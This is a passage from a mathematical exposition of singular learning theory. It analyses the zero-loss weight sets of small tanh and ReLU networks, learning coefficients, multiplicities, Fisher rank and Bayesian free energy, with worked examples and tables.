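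(2, 1, 0, t), (2, 1, t, 0), (0, t, 2, 1), (t, 0, 2, 1) and (t, 1, 2 − t, 1).

The five lines cross at only four points: the start, the two turning points and the end of the swap path. The units can still exchange places, but the path that reverses signs and the loop no longer exist. Two units with the swish activation have the same five lines.

If the activation is also nonzero at 0, a unit with input weight zero outputs a constant, so it is no longer idle. For the exponential function e^z without an output bias, this removes two more lines. The three that remain are (2, 1, 0, t), (0, t, 2, 1) and the split line, which crosses each of the other two once.

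The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is a less obvious case. Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2024), in *Geometry of Critical Sets and Existence of Saddle Branches*, state a lemma for units without biases and any analytic activation that is not a polynomial. It says that units are linearly independent whenever every two of them are. This is true for e^z, but as stated it fails for the logistic function, because

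σ(x) + σ(−x) − 2σ(0) = 0,

although no two of the three functions x ↦ σ(x), σ(−x) and σ(0) are multiples of each other. As a result, two logistic units have an extra way to compute 2σ(x), namely −2σ(−x) + 4σ(0). Without an output bias, their true set consists of the same three lines as for e^z, together with two isolated points, (−2, −1, 4, 0) and (4, 0, −2, −1). Theiss and colleagues allow for such relations by treating activations that are a constant plus an odd function as a separate class. With an output bias, the logistic network is equivalent to a tanh network with an output bias, and all twelve branches return.

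Even activations have a different sign symmetry, in which reversing the sign of the input weight alone leaves the unit unchanged. For example, 1 − e^(−z²) again gives twelve lines and a loop, but the line (2, −1, 0, t) replaces (−2, −1, 0, t).

Fukumizu and Amari extend their description to odd and even activations under a condition due to Věra Kůrková and Paul Kainen. Roughly, every linear relation between units must break up into relations between pairs of units. Sine units with hidden biases violate it, since

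2 sin(x + π/3) + 2 sin(x − π/3) = 2 sin(x).

Here two working units with different biases reproduce a single unit, although neither is idle and neither is a copy of the target.

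## The same sets for ReLU units

ReLU is not analytic, and it has a symmetry that tanh lacks:

ReLU(sz) = s ReLU(z) for every s > 0.

Multiplying a unit's input weight by s and dividing its output weight by s therefore leaves the function unchanged. These two properties change most of the true sets. Some become smooth curves, and others end at an edge, which an analytic set cannot do.

### One unit without biases

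Start with f(x) = a ReLU(bx) and the zero target. If b is positive, the unit responds only to positive inputs, and if b is negative, only to negative ones. Either way it responds to half of the interval [−1, 1], so the average of ReLU(bx)² is b²/6, and

K = a²b²/12.

The true set is the cross ab = 0, as it was for tanh. Here K is a polynomial, so the corner in the activation does not affect the loss.

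That is a consequence of the symmetric inputs. If x is uniform on [−1, 2] instead, the same calculation gives

K = 4a²b²/9 for b > 0 and K = a²b²/18 for b < 0.

At a = 1, the second derivative of K with respect to b jumps from 1/9 to 8/9 as b passes through zero, so K is not analytic there. Its zeros still form the cross, which is an analytic set. In this case, K always lies between a²b²/18 and 4a²b²/9, so estimates of how many weight settings have a small loss under the polynomial a²b² also hold for K, up to a constant factor.

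If x is uniform on [0, 1], no input is negative, so a unit with b ≤ 0 outputs zero for every input, whatever a is. The true set then consists of the half-plane b ≤ 0 and the half-line a = 0, b > 0.

### Rescaling and the one-unit target

Return to inputs on [−1, 1], and let the target be A ReLU(Bx) with A nonzero and B positive. The network must be zero for negative x and have slope AB for positive x. So b must be positive, and

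W₀ = {ab = AB, b > 0}.

For the target 2 ReLU(x), this curve contains (2, 1), (1, 2), (4, 0.5) and (0.01, 200). With tanh, the target 2 tanh(x) had only two true settings, (2, 1) and (−2, −1). The second fails for ReLU, because −2 ReLU(−x) is zero for positive inputs.

The loss is

K = (ab − AB)²/12 for b > 0 and K = (a²b² + A²B²)/12 for b ≤ 0.

The two formulas agree at b = 0, but their slopes differ. For the target 2 ReLU(x) and a = 1, the slope of K in the b direction is 0 just below b = 0 and −1/3 just above it. K equals 1/3 along this crease, so no true setting lies on it, and K is a polynomial near every true setting.

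The curve is the graph of a = AB/b, so it is smooth and has no singular points. The Fisher information matrix is nevertheless degenerate all along it. For b > 0, the derivatives of the output with respect to a and b are b ReLU(x) and a ReLU(x), which are multiples of each other. The matrix is

(1/6) × [b², ab; ab, a²],

with eigenvalues 0 and (a² + b²)/6. The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction (a, −b), which is tangent to the curve. None of this depends on the target, so a ReLU unit has a degenerate Fisher matrix at every weight setting. Wei and colleagues prove the same for ReLU networks of any depth. For a tanh network, by contrast, the matrix is degenerate only where a unit is redundant. A model can therefore fail the classical conditions everywhere, even when its true set has no crossing.

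The other eigenvalue measures how steeply K rises on either side of the curve. It is 0.83 at (2, 1) and about 6,700 at (0.01, 200), although both settings compute the same function. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, recall this discrepancy as an objection to measuring a model's complexity by the flatness of its loss. They prefer the learning coefficient because it stays the same under smooth changes of coordinates.

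The curve also shows how a crossing can appear as the target changes. If the target is θ ReLU(x) and the inputs are uniform on [−√3, √3], so that x has variance 1, the loss for b > 0 is ¼(ab − θ)². For small positive θ, the curve ab = θ follows the positive b-axis towards the origin, turns sharply, and leaves along the positive a-axis. Its minimum distance from the origin is √(2θ), which is 0.14 for θ = 0.01. The curve is smooth for every positive θ, but at θ = 0 it becomes a sharp corner, and the negative half-axes join the true set to complete the cross.

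### Units that never fire

Now add a hidden bias, f(x) = a ReLU(bx + c), and return to the zero target. On [−1, 1], the largest value of bx + c is |b| + c. If this is zero or negative, the unit never fires, meaning that it outputs zero for every input. The true set is

W₀ = {a = 0} ∪ {c ≤ −|b|}.

One true setting is (a, b, c) = (5, 1, −2), which gives the network 5 ReLU(x − 2). In the plane of b and c, the condition c ≤ −|b| describes a quarter of the plane, a wedge with a right angle at the origin. Since a can take any value, the wedge extends into a solid region of the three-dimensional weight space. If b and c are independent standard normal variables, the unit computes the zero function with probability 1/4.

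*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) classifies ReLU units by the position of their corner, which here is x = −c/b. A unit whose corner lies outside the data is called a "dead neuron" if it outputs zero on all the data, or a "linear neuron" if it is active on all the data, since its output there is a straight line. In the plane of b and c, dead units fill the quarter c ≤ −|b|, linear units fill the opposite quarter c ≥ |b|, and units with their corner among the data fill the remaining half.

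For a tanh unit with a hidden bias, the true set was a plane and a line, and its only singular point was the origin. With ReLU, the singular points form a surface. Inside the wedge, the true set fills the space around each point, so every point there, including those with a = 0, is a manifold point of dimension 3. Outside the wedge, the true set is just the plane a = 0, which is smooth. On the wedge's surface, c = −|b|, moving into the wedge stays in the true set, but moving the opposite way leaves it unless a = 0. The tangent directions do not form a vector space at any point of this surface, so every point of it is singular.

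The loss has a closed form here too. For c between −|b| and |b|,

K = a²(|b| + c)³/(12|b|).

At a = b = 1, raising c from −1 to −0.9 increases the loss from 0 to 0.00008. The first two derivatives of K with respect to c are continuous at c = −1, but the third jumps from 0 to ½.

An input distribution that covers the whole line, such as the normal distribution, removes most of the wedge. A unit with b ≠ 0 fires for some sufficiently large positive or negative x, so only units with b = 0 and c ≤ 0 never fire. The true set becomes

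W₀ = {a = 0} ∪ {b = 0, c ≤ 0},

a plane and a half-plane that meet at right angles. Its singular points are those on the half-line where the two meet and those on the edge of the half-plane, b = c = 0. For tanh, the change from bounded to normal inputs did not affect the true set at all.

With an output bias d and bounded inputs, the true set has three parts. In the first, a and d are zero. In the second, the unit never fires and d is zero. In the third, b = 0 and c > 0, so the unit returns the constant ac, which the bias d = −ac cancels. The second part is three-dimensional and the others are two-dimensional.

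### Why these sets are not analytic

A set is not analytic if it contains a point near which it is not the common zero set of any analytic functions.

For bounded inputs, the true set is not the set of common zeros of any analytic functions near the point (1, 1, −1), which is on the surface of the wedge. Suppose it were, inside some small ball around this point. Part of the ball lies in the interior of the wedge, so each function would be zero on an open region. It would then be zero on the whole ball, by the same Taylor series argument that extended f = f₀ beyond the interval [−1, 1], and all points in the ball would be true settings. But (1, 1, −0.99) is not a true setting, because the unit fires for x > 0.99, and every ball around (1, 1, −1) contains similar points.

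When the inputs range over the whole real line, the point (1, 0, 0) lies on the edge of the half-plane. Along the line of points (1, 0, t), an analytic function of the weights is an analytic function of t, so if it is zero for t ≤ 0, it is also zero for small positive t. But the network returns the constant t at (1, 0, t) when t > 0, so these weights are not true.

Both proofs are about the sets themselves, so they show that no analytic function has the same zeros as K. The sets are still simple in the sense that they are semialgebraic, which means that polynomial equations and inequalities describe them completely.

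### Two units

Without biases, every ReLU unit is a multiple of either ReLU(x) or ReLU(−x), so two ReLU units can combine much more freely than two tanh units.

Let p be the sum of a_i b_i over the units with positive input weights, and n the sum over those with negative input weights. The network's slope is p for positive x and n for negative x. For the target 2 ReLU(x), the loss is therefore

K = [(p − 2)² + n²]/12,

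and the zero target gives the same formula without the 2. The conditions for a true setting depend on the signs of the input weights.

| Input weights | Zero target | Target 2 ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ > 0, b₂ > 0 | a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0 | a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 2 |
| b₁ > 0, b₂ < 0 | a₁ = a₂ = 0 | a₁b₁ = 2, a₂ = 0 |
| b₁ < 0, b₂ > 0 | a₁ = a₂ = 0 | a₁ = 0, a₂b₂ = 2 |
| b₁ < 0, b₂ < 0 | a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0 | no true settings |

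For the zero target, the ReLU network's set of true weights includes the part of the linear units' cone a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0 where the input weights have the same sign. Where the signs are opposite, the units respond to different inputs and cannot cancel, so each must output zero on its own.

For the target 2 ReLU(x), the true settings with both input weights positive are exactly the solutions of a single equation, and they form a smooth three-dimensional piece. This piece includes the true settings with a split unit, such as (0.5, 1, 1.5, 1), and many with an idle one, such as (2, 1, 0, 3). With tanh, these two kinds of setting lay on different lines that crossed at (2, 1, 0, 1), but with ReLU the set is smooth at that point.

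The piece ends at b₂ = 0, and whether the true set continues past it depends on a₂. At (2, 1, 1, 0), for example, raising b₂ to 0.1 and reducing a₁ to 1.9 gives another true setting, since 1.9 + 0.1 = 2. Lowering b₂ to −0.1 and raising a₁ to 2.1 also keeps the sum at 2, but unit 2 then responds to negative inputs, where unit 1 cannot compensate, and the loss is 0.0017. The true set continues to negative b₂ only where a₂ = 0, as a two-dimensional sheet on which a₁b₁ = 2 and b₂ is free. A second sheet, with the units exchanged, begins at b₁ = 0.

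This set is not analytic either. Near (2, 1, 1, 0), an analytic function that is zero on the piece with b₂ > 0 is also zero on the rest of the surface a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 2, including points with b₂ < 0 that are not true weights. Every point on the edges b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 0 is singular.

We can draw the edge in two dimensions by fixing both output weights at 1 and using the target ReLU(x). The true settings are then the nonnegative input weights with b₁ + b₂ = 1. They form a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), with one unit idle at each end. Past the end (1, 0), at (1.1, −0.1), the loss is again 0.0017.

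Biases allow combinations in which neither unit is idle and neither is a copy of the target. On [−1, 1],

ReLU(x) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x + 1) − 1.

The unit ReLU(x + 1) is a linear neuron, so adding the output bias −1 gives the line x. Adding this line to ReLU(−x) produces ReLU(x), which has its corner in the same place but its flat side on the left. The identity can fail outside the interval. At x = −2, ReLU(x) is 0, but ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x + 1) − 1 is 1.

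### What a theory of analytic losses leaves out

Watanabe's theory rests on Hironaka's theorem, which requires K to be analytic. The theorem leads to the volume law, which states that the volume of weights with loss below ε shrinks like ε^λ times a power of log(1/ε), where λ is the learning coefficient. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states this law for a real-analytic K and a smooth, positive prior density over the weights. Kurumadani assumes that the log density ratio is analytic in the weights near every true setting, and derives bounds on λ only for analytic activations.

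The theory sometimes applies to ReLU networks anyway. For a single unit with symmetric inputs and no biases, the loss is a polynomial when the target is zero. When the target is also a single unit, the loss is a polynomial near the true set, which is enough for a local calculation.

With a hidden bias, the zero target and bounded inputs, the wedge of weights where units never fire has positive volume. The volume of weights with K below ε therefore does not shrink to zero as ε does, so the exponent is λ = 0. An analytic K has this exponent only if it is zero everywhere.

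The difference between analytic and non-analytic activations can also be too small for any realistic data set to reveal. If we replace ReLU with the steep swish function z/(1 + e^(−100z)), which is analytic, then with a hidden bias the true set for the zero target is the same plane and line as for tanh, without ReLU's solid wedge. But at (5, 1, −2), which lies inside that wedge, the loss is about 4 × 10⁻⁸⁹. No realistic amount of data could distinguish this setting from a true one, so the ReLU set describes the behaviour of the steep swish network better than the network's own true set does.

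Muta and Imaizumi prove that, for an analytic loss, the matrix of second derivatives at a local minimum has at most 2λ positive eigenvalues. To test what happens when this assumption fails, they built three-input networks that compute the zero function because every unit in the last hidden layer is idle, and estimated λ numerically. For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, twice the estimate was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. For ReLU, they report that the results "do not clearly support the claim".

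### An upper bound from silent units

In *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) study the free energy by using the silent units directly instead of Hironaka's theorem. To get the free energy, average the probability density that the model assigns to the observed outputs over the prior, then take minus the logarithm. For n data points and an analytic model, its expected value grows like nS + λ log n, where S is the entropy of the noise.

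They start from an inequality that does not require K to be differentiable. For any set W of weights, the expected free energy is at most

nS − log ∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior density and the integral runs over W only. For one unit with a hidden bias and the zero target, let W be the wedge. K is zero throughout it, so the integral is just its prior probability. If b and c have independent standard normal priors, this probability is 1/4, and the expected free energy is at most nS + log 4 for every n. The log n term has disappeared, in agreement with λ = 0.

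For larger targets, Nagayasu and Watanabe choose W so that every redundant unit outputs zero and the weights needed to reproduce the target are within about 1/√n of their correct values. On this set K is at most a constant divided by n, and each of those needed weights reduces the volume by a factor of √n. The expected free energy is then at most nS + λ_ReLU log n plus a constant. For bounded inputs, λ_ReLU is half the number of weights in the smallest network they assume generated the data. Extra layers do not increase it, because a layer with positive weights and biases acts as a linear map on the non-negative outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer can undo that map.

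When inputs are unbounded, units in the first hidden layer can no longer output zero for every input throughout a full-dimensional region of weight space. Their output weights must be small instead, which raises the bound. For one input, a one-unit target with both biases and a two-unit network, the bound is 2 with bounded inputs and 2.5 with unbounded inputs. For comparison, half the network's weight count of seven is 3.5. The bound of 2 can be lowered to 1.5, because it counts all four of the target's weights even though rescaling leaves one combination of them free.

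### Cutting up the inputs

Aoyagi aims to find exact values of λ by dividing the inputs into regions according to which units fire. Within a region, every active unit is linear, so the problem reduces to linear networks, whose learning coefficients Aoyagi had already calculated. In the theorem for one hidden layer, Aoyagi groups the units and adds up the coefficients of the corresponding linear networks. For a single unit with a hidden bias and a one-unit target whose corner lies among the data, the formula gives λ = 1. This is correct because the unit has three weights, and K stays constant along the rescaling direction and curves upwards in the other two.

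Aoyagi removes a unit from the calculation only if it outputs zero on all inputs for every weight setting near the true one. The unit meets this condition at (5, 1, −2) but not at (5, 1, −1), which is on the surface of the wedge, because even a slight increase in c makes its output nonzero near x = 1.

The regions move when the weights change, and this matters if two units share a corner. For example, suppose the target is 2 ReLU(x) and the network computes ReLU(x + δ) + ReLU(x − δ) for small positive δ. The two functions differ only between −δ and δ, and the loss is δ³/6. If the boundary between the regions stayed at x = 0, the linear formulas on both sides would match the target exactly, and the loss would appear to be zero. Near such a split unit, with hidden biases and no output bias, treating the regions as fixed gives λ = 1, but the cubic term raises it to 4/3. Aoyagi's proof relies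 on an estimate for a fixed region of inputs, so this case seems to need a separate argument. Where the second unit is silent, both calculations give λ = 1.

### Cutting up the weights

One can also divide the weight space, as *Algebraic Approach to Ridge-Regularized Mean Squared Error Minimization* (Fukasaku, Kabata and Okuno, 2025) does for a finite data set and a loss with a ridge penalty, a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. Its sets consist of local minima of this penalised loss, so they are not true sets as defined here. For example, the penalty breaks the rescaling symmetry. Among all settings with ab = 2, it is smallest at a = b = √2 and a = b = −√2, and only the positive pair computes 2 ReLU(x).

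For each data point and each unit, the sign of bx + c determines whether the unit fires. Fixing all these signs selects a region of weight space in which the loss is a polynomial. Fukasaku and colleagues first eliminate the output weights, which have a unique best value for given b and c. The reduced loss is a ratio of polynomials in each region. They then use Gröbner bases to find its critical points inside the regions and on their boundaries, merge the lists, and discard the points that are not minima. To identify these, they compare each candidate with 20 random points 0.001 away, a numerical check that does not prove the remaining points are minima.

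With two hidden units and five data points there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign patterns. For one-dimensional inputs, each unit switches on or off at a single point, so only 10 patterns per unit are possible, or 100 for the pair. A third hidden unit would raise the total from 1,024 to 32,768 and make each system of equations harder to solve, so the method is practical only for very small networks.

The calculation found one curve of local minima and eight isolated ones. Along the curve, both units are active on the same two data points and inactive on the other three, so output can shift from one unit to the other without changing the fit or the penalty. This curve is a remnant of the split unit. The eight isolated minima all lie on boundaries between regions, and in each a working unit has its corner at a data point. In four of the eight, the other unit has b = c = 0 and is idle. A search for points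 inside the regions where the gradient is zero would have missed all eight.

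## How the loss behaves around the true set

The population loss K is zero at every true setting, but it rises faster around some of them than around others. Where it rises slowly, more of the surrounding weight space has a small loss. Bayesian learning depends on this volume, so it can give much more probability to the region around one true setting than to the region around another, even though both settings compute the same function.

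### Curvature along the cross

For one tanh unit without biases and the zero target, the Fisher information matrix at a true setting is also the matrix of second derivatives of K. If diag(p, q) stands for the matrix with p and q on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, it is

- diag(0, a²/3) at (a, 0),
- diag(1 − tanh(b)/b, 0) at (0, b),
- diag(0, 0) at the origin.

At (2, 0), for example, K has curvature 4/3 in the b direction and none in the a direction. The rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent directions with nonzero curvature, is 1 everywhere on the cross except at the origin, where it is 0. Along the diagonal through the origin, K rises only as the fourth power of the distance from the origin, with K ≈ s⁴/6 at (s, s).

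The curvature decreases gradually toward the crossing. At (0.1, 0) it is 0.0033, 400 times smaller than at (2, 0). The strip of low loss around each axis therefore widens as it approaches the origin.

### The area where the loss is small

To measure this, we can replace K by a²b²/6. In the square where a and b both lie between −1 and 1, this changes K by a factor between 0.71 and 1, which does not affect the exponents below. The condition K ≤ ε then becomes |ab| ≤ δ, with δ = √(6ε).

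This region consists of a small central square and four arms. In the central square, |a| and |b| are both at most √δ, so its area is 4δ. The arm along the positive a-axis runs from a = √δ to a = 1, and at each a it covers the values of b between −δ/a and δ/a. Its area is the integral of 2δ/a, which is 2δ ln(1/√δ) = δ ln(1/δ). Adding the four arms to the square gives

area = 4δ(1 + ln(1/δ)).

The logarithm arises because the strips widen. The part of an arm between a = ½ and a = 1 has area 2δ ln 2 ≈ 1.39δ. The part between ¼ and ½ is half as long and twice as wide, so it has the same area, as does each part given by a further halving of a, down to √δ. The number of these parts grows like ln(1/δ).

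The table compares the cross with two simpler true sets in the same square, a single point with K = (a² + b²)/6 and a line with K = b²/6.

| δ | Area for a single point | Area for a line | Area for the cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.4 | 1.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.00031 | 0.04 | 0.224 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000031 | 0.004 | 0.0316 |

The volume law has the form ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), where λ is the learning coefficient and m is the multiplicity. The area for the single point is πδ² = 6πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. The area for the line is 4δ, which is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = ½ and m = 1. The area for the cross has the same power of ε and an extra logarithm, so λ = ½ and m = 2. In a small enough neighbourhood of any other point of the cross, the area has no logarithm, so m = 1. The crossing therefore raises m from 1 to 2 and leaves λ at ½.

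One can also find λ and m by averaging K^z over the weights for a variable exponent z. Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, extends this average to complex z and reads λ and m from the place where it first becomes infinite. For a²b² on the square, the average is

1/(2z + 1)².

The zeta function becomes infinite at z = −½, so λ = ½, and the square in its denominator gives m = 2. For b² alone, the zeta function is 1/(2z + 1), so m = 1.

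With two weights, we can also find λ graphically. We plot each term aᵖb^q of the loss as the point (p, q), add everything above and to the right of each point, and take the convex hull. If the diagonal enters this region at (s, s), then λ = 1/s, provided the coordinates satisfy a certain condition. The single term a²b² gives s = 2 and λ = ½. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) turn this rule into an algorithm that finds a suitable change of coordinates and always terminates for polynomials in two variables. They note that with more weights, exact values are known only for special models, and researchers otherwise estimate λ by sampling.

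A crossing does not always raise m. If the unit has a hidden bias, the true set is the plane a = 0 and the line b = c = 0. K rises quadratically in one direction from the plane and in two directions from the line, so λ is ½ on the plane and 1 on the line. At the origin, the substitution c = bu from the earlier section turns K into a²b² times a positive function and multiplies the volume element by |b|. The average of K^z then behaves like 1/((2z + 1)(2z + 2)), which gives λ = ½ and m = 1, the same as on the rest of the plane. If the network also has an output bias, the true set consists of two surfaces. λ is 1 on both, and m is 2 where they cross, so the logarithm reappears there.

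### From volume to free energy

Watanabe's theorem adds a second term to the λ log n in the free energy. For n data points, apart from the part that comes from the noise alone, the free energy is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded,

assuming that K is analytic and that the prior covers a bounded region containing the true set, among other conditions.

The volume law explains the formula. The free energy is minus the logarithm of an average over the prior. A setting with loss K contributes to this average roughly in proportion to e^(−nK), so settings with K well above 1/n add little to it. The average is therefore roughly the volume where K is below 1/n, which is n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Minus the logarithm of this volume gives the formula's two terms, λ log n and −(m−1) log log n.

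For the cross, the log n and log log n terms in the free energy are ½ log n − log log n. With 1,000 data points this is 3.45 − 1.93 = 1.52, and with a million it is 6.91 − 2.63 = 4.28. A regular model with two weights has log n instead, which is 6.91 and 13.82 at the same sample sizes. The log log n term comes from the crossing and is not negligible at these sample sizes, though it shrinks relative to ½ log n as n grows.

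The expected error of Bayesian prediction is the amount by which the expected free energy grows when one more data point arrives. Aoyagi states it as about

λ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n).

For the cross, the second term lowers the error by 29% at n = 1,000 and by 14% at n = 1,000,000, compared with a single line.

Both formulas refer to the true set as a whole, but λ can differ from point to point. Kurumadani (2024) emphasises in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* that one must calculate a local λ at every true setting and take the smallest, because the largest volume dominates. If several points share the smallest λ, the one with the greatest m determines the result.

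### Two units and the zero function

With two units, the true set for the zero function consists of the six planes on which g₀ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ and g₁ = a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³ are both zero. Near any true setting, K lies between two constant multiples of g₀² + g₁². We can simplify this further, because Aoyagi proves that λ depends only on the ideal that such functions generate. The elimination step that produced the six planes therefore lets us replace K by

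(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)² + (a₂b₂(b₂² − b₁²))².

At ordinary points of five of the planes, both brackets change to first order in independent directions, so the Fisher matrix has rank 2 and K rises quadratically in two directions. Each direction contributes ½ to λ, so λ = 1.

The exception is the plane b₁ = b₂ = 0. At its point (1, 0, 2, 0) the set is perfectly smooth, and no other plane passes through it. The output's derivatives with respect to b₁ and b₂ are x and 2x, which are multiples of each other, so moving b₁ by −2t and b₂ by t has no first-order effect. The network then computes

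tanh(−2tx) + 2 tanh(tx) = 2t³x³ + …,

and its loss is about 2t⁶/7. For t = 0.1 this is 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, while raising b₂ alone by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.0066. Halving t divides the loss by about 64, whereas halving a change in b₂ alone divides it by about 4.

The region where K is below ε thus has a width proportional to ε^(1/2) in one direction across the plane and ε^(1/6) in the other. Multiplying the widths adds their exponents, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The graphical rule gives the same value, since for u² + v⁶ the diagonal enters the region at (3/2, 3/2). Kurumadani expresses this calculation as a count of weights equal to 2λ, in which a weight that affects the model to first order counts as 1 and one whose effect begins at order k counts as 1/k. Here the count is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3.

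For general output weights, the direction without a first-order effect is b₁ = −a₂t, b₂ = a₁t. Moving along it gives

g₁ = a₁a₂(a₁² − a₂²)t³.

The factor in front of t³ is zero when a₁ = 0, a₂ = 0 or a₂ = ±a₁, and these are exactly the four lines where other planes cross this one. One might expect λ to fall further there. Close to such a line, away from the origin, K behaves like u² + w²v⁶, where w measures the distance from the line along the plane. The area where |w||v|³ ≤ δ in the square is

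6δ^(1/3) − 2δ,

compared with 4δ^(1/3) for |v|³ ≤ δ alone. The crossing enlarges the area by half but changes neither the power nor the logarithm, so λ is still 2/3 and m is still 1. Even at the origin, where all six planes meet, the values are the same.

| Where in the true set | Example | Planes through the point | Fisher rank | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an ordinary point of the other five planes | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
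| a line where a₁ = a₂ = 0 crosses a plane other than b₁ = b₂ = 0 | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| an ordinary point of b₁ = b₂ = 0 | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| a line where b₁ = b₂ = 0 crosses another plane | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| the origin | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

The smallest value is 2/3, so the free energy grows like (2/3) log n, compared with 2 log n for a regular model with four weights.

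### Two units and a one-unit target

For the target 2 tanh(x), the true set consists of twelve lines. On eight of them one unit contributes nothing to the output, and on the other four both units contribute.

At a typical point of an idle line, such as (2, 1, 0, 3), the derivatives with respect to a₁, b₁ and a₂ are tanh(x), 2x(1 − tanh²(x)) and tanh(3x). These are linearly independent, so the Fisher matrix has rank 3. K rises quadratically in all three directions across the line, so λ = 3/2.

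The split lines are flatter. At (1, 1, 1, 1) both units compute tanh(x), so the derivatives come in equal pairs and the rank is only 2. Raising one input weight by t and lowering the other by t gives

tanh((1 + t)x) + tanh((1 − t)x),

in which the first-order changes cancel. The remaining difference from the target is proportional to t², and the loss is about 0.05t⁴. At t = 0.1 it is 0.000005, compared with about 0.0006 when only one of the input weights rises by 0.1. K is therefore quadratic in two directions across the line and quartic in the third, which gives λ = ½ + ½ + ¼ = 5/4.

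The crossing points again have the λ of the flatter branch:

| Where in the true set | Example | Fisher rank | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an ordinary point of an idle line | (2, 1, 0, 3) | 3 | 3/2 | 1 |
| the crossing of two idle lines | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 3/2 | 2 |
| an ordinary point of a split line | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 5/4 | 1 |
| the crossing of an idle line and a split line | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 5/4 | 1 |

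Aoyagi's theorem for one input gives all four values of λ as sums of contributions from groups of units with the same input weight, up to sign. A unit that matches the target contributes 1. An idle unit with a different input weight contributes ½, whether or not that weight is zero. Two units that both match the target's input weight contribute 5/4 together, which is ¼ less than a matching unit and an idle unit contribute in separate groups.

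The whole network therefore has λ = 5/4. As n grows, the volume with loss below 1/n shrinks like n^(−5/4) around the split lines and like n^(−3/2) around the idle ones. The ratio of the first volume to the second grows like n^(1/4), apart from constants and logarithms, so a Bayesian learner gradually favours settings in which both units contribute to the output. Raising the ratio tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data.

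### Flat and smooth at the same time

Some smooth points in the tables are more degenerate than crossings. The true set is a single plane near (1, 0, 2, 0), where λ = 2/3, and two crossing planes near (0, 2, 0, 0), where λ = 1. For the one-unit target, (1, 1, 1, 1) lies in the middle of a straight line and has a smaller λ than the crossing at (2, 1, 0, 0).

This is possible because λ depends on how fast K rises, while smoothness depends only on where K is zero. The functions v² and v⁶ are zero at the same point, but the interval where v⁶ is below 0.000001 is a hundred times longer than the interval where v² is. Wei and colleagues call a model minimally singular if K is a sum of squares in suitable coordinates near each true setting, with fewer squares than weights. The true set is then a smooth manifold, and λ is half the number of squares. The points (1, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) show that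 the set can also be smooth when K does not have this form.

The Fisher rank does not determine λ either. It is the number of independent directions in which K rises quadratically, so λ is at least half the rank. But λ differs between (0, 2, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2, 0), which both have rank 1, and is the same at (1, 0, 2, 0) and the origin, even though their ranks differ.

Something similar happens in the set of functions. For networks whose activation is a power of the input, the earlier section described functions where this set is singular even though no unit is idle or redundant. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives λ = d/2 and m = 1 at these functions, although one would expect a smaller λ. Here d is the number of weights minus the dimension of the symmetry group. If every true setting has full rank apart from those symmetries, λ has its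 ordinary value, whatever the shape of the set of functions.

### Any number of units

For H tanh units without biases and the zero target, the learning coefficient is

λ = (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2),

where i is the whole part of √H. Aoyagi and Watanabe, in *Resolution of Singularities and the Generalization Error with Bayesian Estimation*, derived it by finding a change of variables that makes K a normal crossing.

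A rougher argument shows where the expression comes from. Suppose all H input weights are at most s in absolute value, which restricts the volume to a fraction proportional to s^H. The coefficient g_k contains the input weights to the power 2k + 1, so it is at most about s^(2k+1), and K is below ε roughly when every g_k is below √ε. Now choose s so that s^(2i+1) = √ε, which means s = ε^(1/(4i+2)). The coefficients g_i, g_(i+1) and so on are then small enough whatever the output weights are. The first i coefficients still need suitable output weights, and each of them leaves only a fraction √ε/s^(2k+1) of the remaining volume. Adding the exponents of ε gives

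H/(4i + 2) + i/2 − i²/(4i + 2) = (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2).

With two units and i = 1, the input weights contribute 1/3 and the single remaining condition on the output weights contributes another 1/3.

The argument works for any i from 0 to H, and setting i to the integer part of √H gives the smallest exponent. It proves only that the volume is at least this large, so it bounds λ from above. Aoyagi and Watanabe's work was needed to show that no other region contains more volume.

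The last column of the table gives the local λ at a typical setting where all output weights are zero.

| Hidden units H | λ | H/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 2 | 8 |
| 100 | 5 | 50 |
| 128 | 5.65 | 64 |

When H is a perfect square, λ is exactly √H/2. Between perfect squares, λ follows a straight line slightly below the curve √H/2. In *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, Watanabe (2026) traces this upper bound to a 2001 proof that also confines the input weights to a shrinking region.

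The slow growth of λ with H depends on the higher-order terms in the Taylor series of tanh. If the units were linear, the true set would contain all weights for which the products a_h b_h sum to zero, and λ would be ½ for every H.

### Kurumadani's counting rule

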